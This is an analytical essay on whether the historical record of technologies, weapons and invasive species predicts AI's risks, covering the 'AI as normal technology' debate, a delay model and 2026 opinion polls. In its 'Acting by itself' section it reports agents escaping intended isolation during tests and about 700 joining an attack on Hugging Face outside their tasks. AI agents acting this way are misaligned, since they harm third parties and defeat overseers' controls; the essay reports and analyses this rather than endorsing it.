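If AI is a general-purpose technology, the record is good. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies, from growing crops to nanotechnology. They expected nanotechnology to arrive this century. Most countries have not gone on to ban any of the other 23. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a ban on the next one is 1/25, or 4%.

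Weapons have a much worse record. Most countries have promised by treaty not to have four of eight well-known modern ones: landmines, poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear weapons. The other four are machine guns, tanks, submarines and bombers. This gives 5/10, or 50%.

Nobody has a good record for new kinds of agents, meaning things that pursue goals of their own. The closest comparison may be plants and animals that people bring to a new country. Biologists' rough rule is that one in ten species that establish themselves in the wild becomes a pest, though vertebrates seem to become pests more often. By Scott Alexander's count, more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors close to 100% of the time.

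| If AI belongs with | Bad outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Most countries later ban it | 4% |
| Modern weapons | Most countries later give it up by treaty | 50% |
| Species newly established in the wild | It becomes a pest | about 10% |
| More intelligent human species | It replaces the others | close to 100% |

The outcomes in these rows aren't equally bad, so the rows aren't all forecasts of the same thing. Using human extinction as the outcome throughout is worse, because none of the 23 technologies or eight weapons has caused it. Laplace's rule then depends only on the length of each list, and gives 4% for the technologies and 10% for the weapons. Counting the locomotive, the iron rail and the signal box as separate inventions would lower the 4%.

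AI may also belong to several classes at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main ways AI could cause extinction. The first is through accidents and misuse, as with a weapon. Researchers have already shown that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. The second is through AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests, as a new kind of agent might. If someone weighted the classes at, say, 70% for general-purpose technologies, 20% for weapons and 10% for species in the wild, the forecast would be 0.7 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 14%. Most of that comes from the weapons, so a small doubt about whether AI is an ordinary tool can affect the forecast more than the whole record of ordinary tools.

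A better approach is to ask why earlier technologies turned out well. If it was because they spread slowly, left people in charge and created new work, a forecaster can check whether AI shares those features. Most of the serious debate about AI and history is about these questions.

### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that the record of past technologies applies to AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each moves at its own pace, and they expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

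*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, since cars and social media had social effects that nobody foresaw. Its main claim is that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it. Many decisions come between building a more capable model and changing society, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to step in. Many of the limits on what AI can do also lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Drugs designed by AI, for example, still have to go through clinical trials.

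In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of its effects. If AI progress instead stalled, as it has in earlier "winters", the economics of ordinary technological change would become a better guide than forecasts of human-level AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

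Adoption so far gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a post on his newsletter How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel describes people taking up AI in the usual way. A few enthusiasts try it, others copy whatever works, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful. One critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

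A more serious limitation is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and don't try to estimate probabilities. A reader can accept their whole account of the median and still put the chance of disaster at 5%, which is above the break-even point if the disaster is bad enough. They also admit that they don't know what will come after the period they describe. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

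### Speed

Alexander and his co-authors expect that break soon. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they predict that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make any list of AI's limits irrelevant. The two camps list their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, but still differ on whether the next decade will bring radical transformation or gradual yearly growth.

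Narayanan and Kapoor warn against taking a midpoint between the two views, because the views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They say that if their own view is wrong, it will probably be wrong "wholesale". So it makes more sense to give each view a probability than to imagine a world halfway between them. Someone who is 80% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view still has to plan for the 20% chance that it is wrong.

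Some effects of AI have already come quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", since officials may act too late if they wait for good evidence and act mistakenly if they don't. Power looms took decades to replace handlooms, but the two cases aren't directly comparable, because a mill owner had to build a factory and a student only has to open a website. Schools will take much longer to reorganize around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

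### Replacing judgement

Earlier machines mostly took over physical work and left people the thinking. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, asks what will be left for human brains once machines supply the brain power too. This question challenges anyone who cites the handloom weavers' grandchildren as a reason for optimism. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that automation helped workers when it came with new tasks that needed people. If machines can do the new tasks too, that reason for optimism disappears.

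Narayanan argues that AI will amplify people's abilities more than it replaces them, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

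Evidence for the argument that AI leaves judgement to people changes quickly and depends on the kind of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and much less on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as the models improve. If reviewers accept papers from later systems, that argument will lose much of its support.

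Replacing judgement also affects how well people can correct mistakes. Herbert Needleman found out what lead was doing to children by measuring the lead in their teeth, and leaded petrol did not impair his ability to measure it. If people come to rely on AI to check things for them, including other AI, a fault in AI could also make it harder for them to find that fault.

### Acting by itself

Unlike a loom, an AI agent can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents managed to communicate with one another during a test in July, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their tasks.

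The incident is a problem for the claim that AI does harm when people deploy it, because the agents attacked another company during the developer's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents properly, which is an ordinary security failure that can be fixed in ordinary ways. They could add that their approach relies on such controls outside the AI. This is a fair answer to one incident, but it means that the controls have to work against a system that looks for ways round them, which is not a problem engineers face with bridges.

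Classing AI as an agent doesn't make disaster certain either. People have long lived with agents they only partly control, such as companies, which pursue profit and sometimes break the law to get it. Courts and regulators usually keep companies in check, helped by employees who refuse or report illegal orders. But an AI system's copies may all share the same fault, so there may be no copy that objects.

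### The best case for going ahead

The best historical argument for AI rests on overall outcomes rather than a list of inventions. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to about 73 now, and average income is more than ten times what it was in 1820. These figures include the effects of leaded petrol, wars fought with new weapons and every forgotten product that hurt its buyers, so the argument doesn't leave out the failures. Over the last two centuries, people who allowed new technologies did far better than people who lived before them.

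But two centuries of averages are weak evidence about the risk of a rare, enormous loss. An earthquake insurer makes a profit in most years, so its accounts look excellent until a major earthquake.

Delay can also do harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent even a few per cent of those deaths, more than a million people would die for each year of delay. Some opponents of a pause compare it with stopping work on electricity in 1880, because so many later inventions depended on electricity.

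In a simple model of whether to delay AI, an ordinary year for humanity counts as one unit of value. AI would raise every later year to 1.1 units, but has a 1 in 22 chance of ending humanity at the start. Over a century, going ahead now has an expected value of 110 × 21/22 = 105 units. Waiting ten years gives 10 units for those years and, if all goes well, 99 for the other 90. Waiting is therefore better if it cuts the risk by just over half a percentage point, from about 4.5% to below about 4.0%.

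The next table shows how far a ten-year wait would have to cut the 4.5% risk to be worthwhile.

| Gain from AI | Counting the next 100 years | Counting the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year 10% better | 0.5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Every year twice as good | no cut would be enough | 0.5 percentage points |

People who expect AI to double the value of life, and who count only the next century, have a sound argument against waiting ten years even if the wait removed all the danger. The argument fails once they also count people in later centuries, who would hardly notice a ten-year delay but would lose everything in a disaster. The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes people would use the ten years to make AI safer, which they might not.

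Finally, optimists can say that nobody has to decide everything now. Companies can release AI in stages, watch what happens and withdraw what does harm. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, alongside work on the AI itself. This approach suits much of what worries people about chatbots, because the harm is gradual and the company can change the product overnight. It works less well where the maker has published the model, because anyone may have a copy, or where the harm comes all at once.

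### Claims that nobody can stop it

Some people skip the forecast and say that AI is coming whatever anyone does, much as Cowen argued that standing still is not an option. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the long history of this claim from a political science perspective. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams modelled technology, and then thought, on the doubling of coal output. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that runaway machine intelligence was certain, though nobody could yet say how it would come about. More recently, Sam Altman has called the coming future "unstoppable".

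Sceptics who extrapolate can be wrong too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini's main worry is that belief in the inevitability of human-level AI can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that are sure someone will build it have a strong reason to race to be first. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

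Historians of technology have often found that outcomes which look inevitable afterwards were open at the time. Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied the refrigerators on sale in America in the 1920s, some of which ran silently on gas, without a motor. She argued that electric models won largely because General Electric and a few other big firms had far more money to develop and advertise them. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks, described how technical systems gain momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but as it acquires investors, engineers and habits, it becomes harder to change and has more influence on them.

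The claim is still partly true, since stopping Gutenberg or any one railway engineer would probably have changed little. But even if societies cannot prevent an invention, they can control how fast it spreads and the rules that govern it, as they have with nuclear reactors. AI will be harder to hold back than human cloning, because it could bring wealth and military power to whoever has it.

The claim that new technologies are inevitable also undermines the argument it usually accompanies, that approval of past technologies justifies confidence in new ones. If nobody could have stopped the printing press, then people being glad of it doesn't show that anyone was right to allow it.

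### Use and approval in 2026

Public use of AI has grown, but approval has not followed, although people who expect the public to endorse AI sometimes point to that use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew Research Center in February, and 49% said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good and 9% think it does more good than harm.

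| Americans who | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used or use ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% | 34% | 44% |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Think so, aged 18 to 29 (Gallup) | 30% | 36% | 47% |

Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may explain some of the latest rise in reported use. Approval has also fallen less steadily than headlines suggest, since the drop only returned opinion to its 2023 level.

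Even so, the figures are evidence against a common explanation of public alarm, that people fear a new technology until they get to know it. Over three years the share of Americans using ChatGPT more than doubled, but the share who thought AI did more harm than good hardly changed. Young adults, who use chatbots most, became much more negative. Three years is a short time, but if the explanation were right, young adults should have been reassured first.

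People who use AI seem to find it at least somewhat useful. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Users worry mostly about what AI will do to everybody. Gallup found that 79% expect it to reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. A worker can sensibly use AI to keep up with colleagues and still wish none of them had it, as many students do with TikTok.

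None of this refutes the prediction that people will eventually endorse AI. Most Americans approved of the atomic bomb at first and regretted it later, whereas most of the early contempt for television has faded. Early opinion, favorable or not, is a poor guide to later opinion. But anyone who dismisses today's disapproval of AI for that reason can't also cite today's use of it as an early sign of approval.

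Adults under 30 are less critical of social media than older adults are, but more critical of AI. Among them, 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. They are among the last people who will remember school or a first job without chatbots. If Gallup asks them again in 2050 and most have come to approve of AI, that will be better evidence for it than the approval of people born this year, who will have nothing to compare it with.
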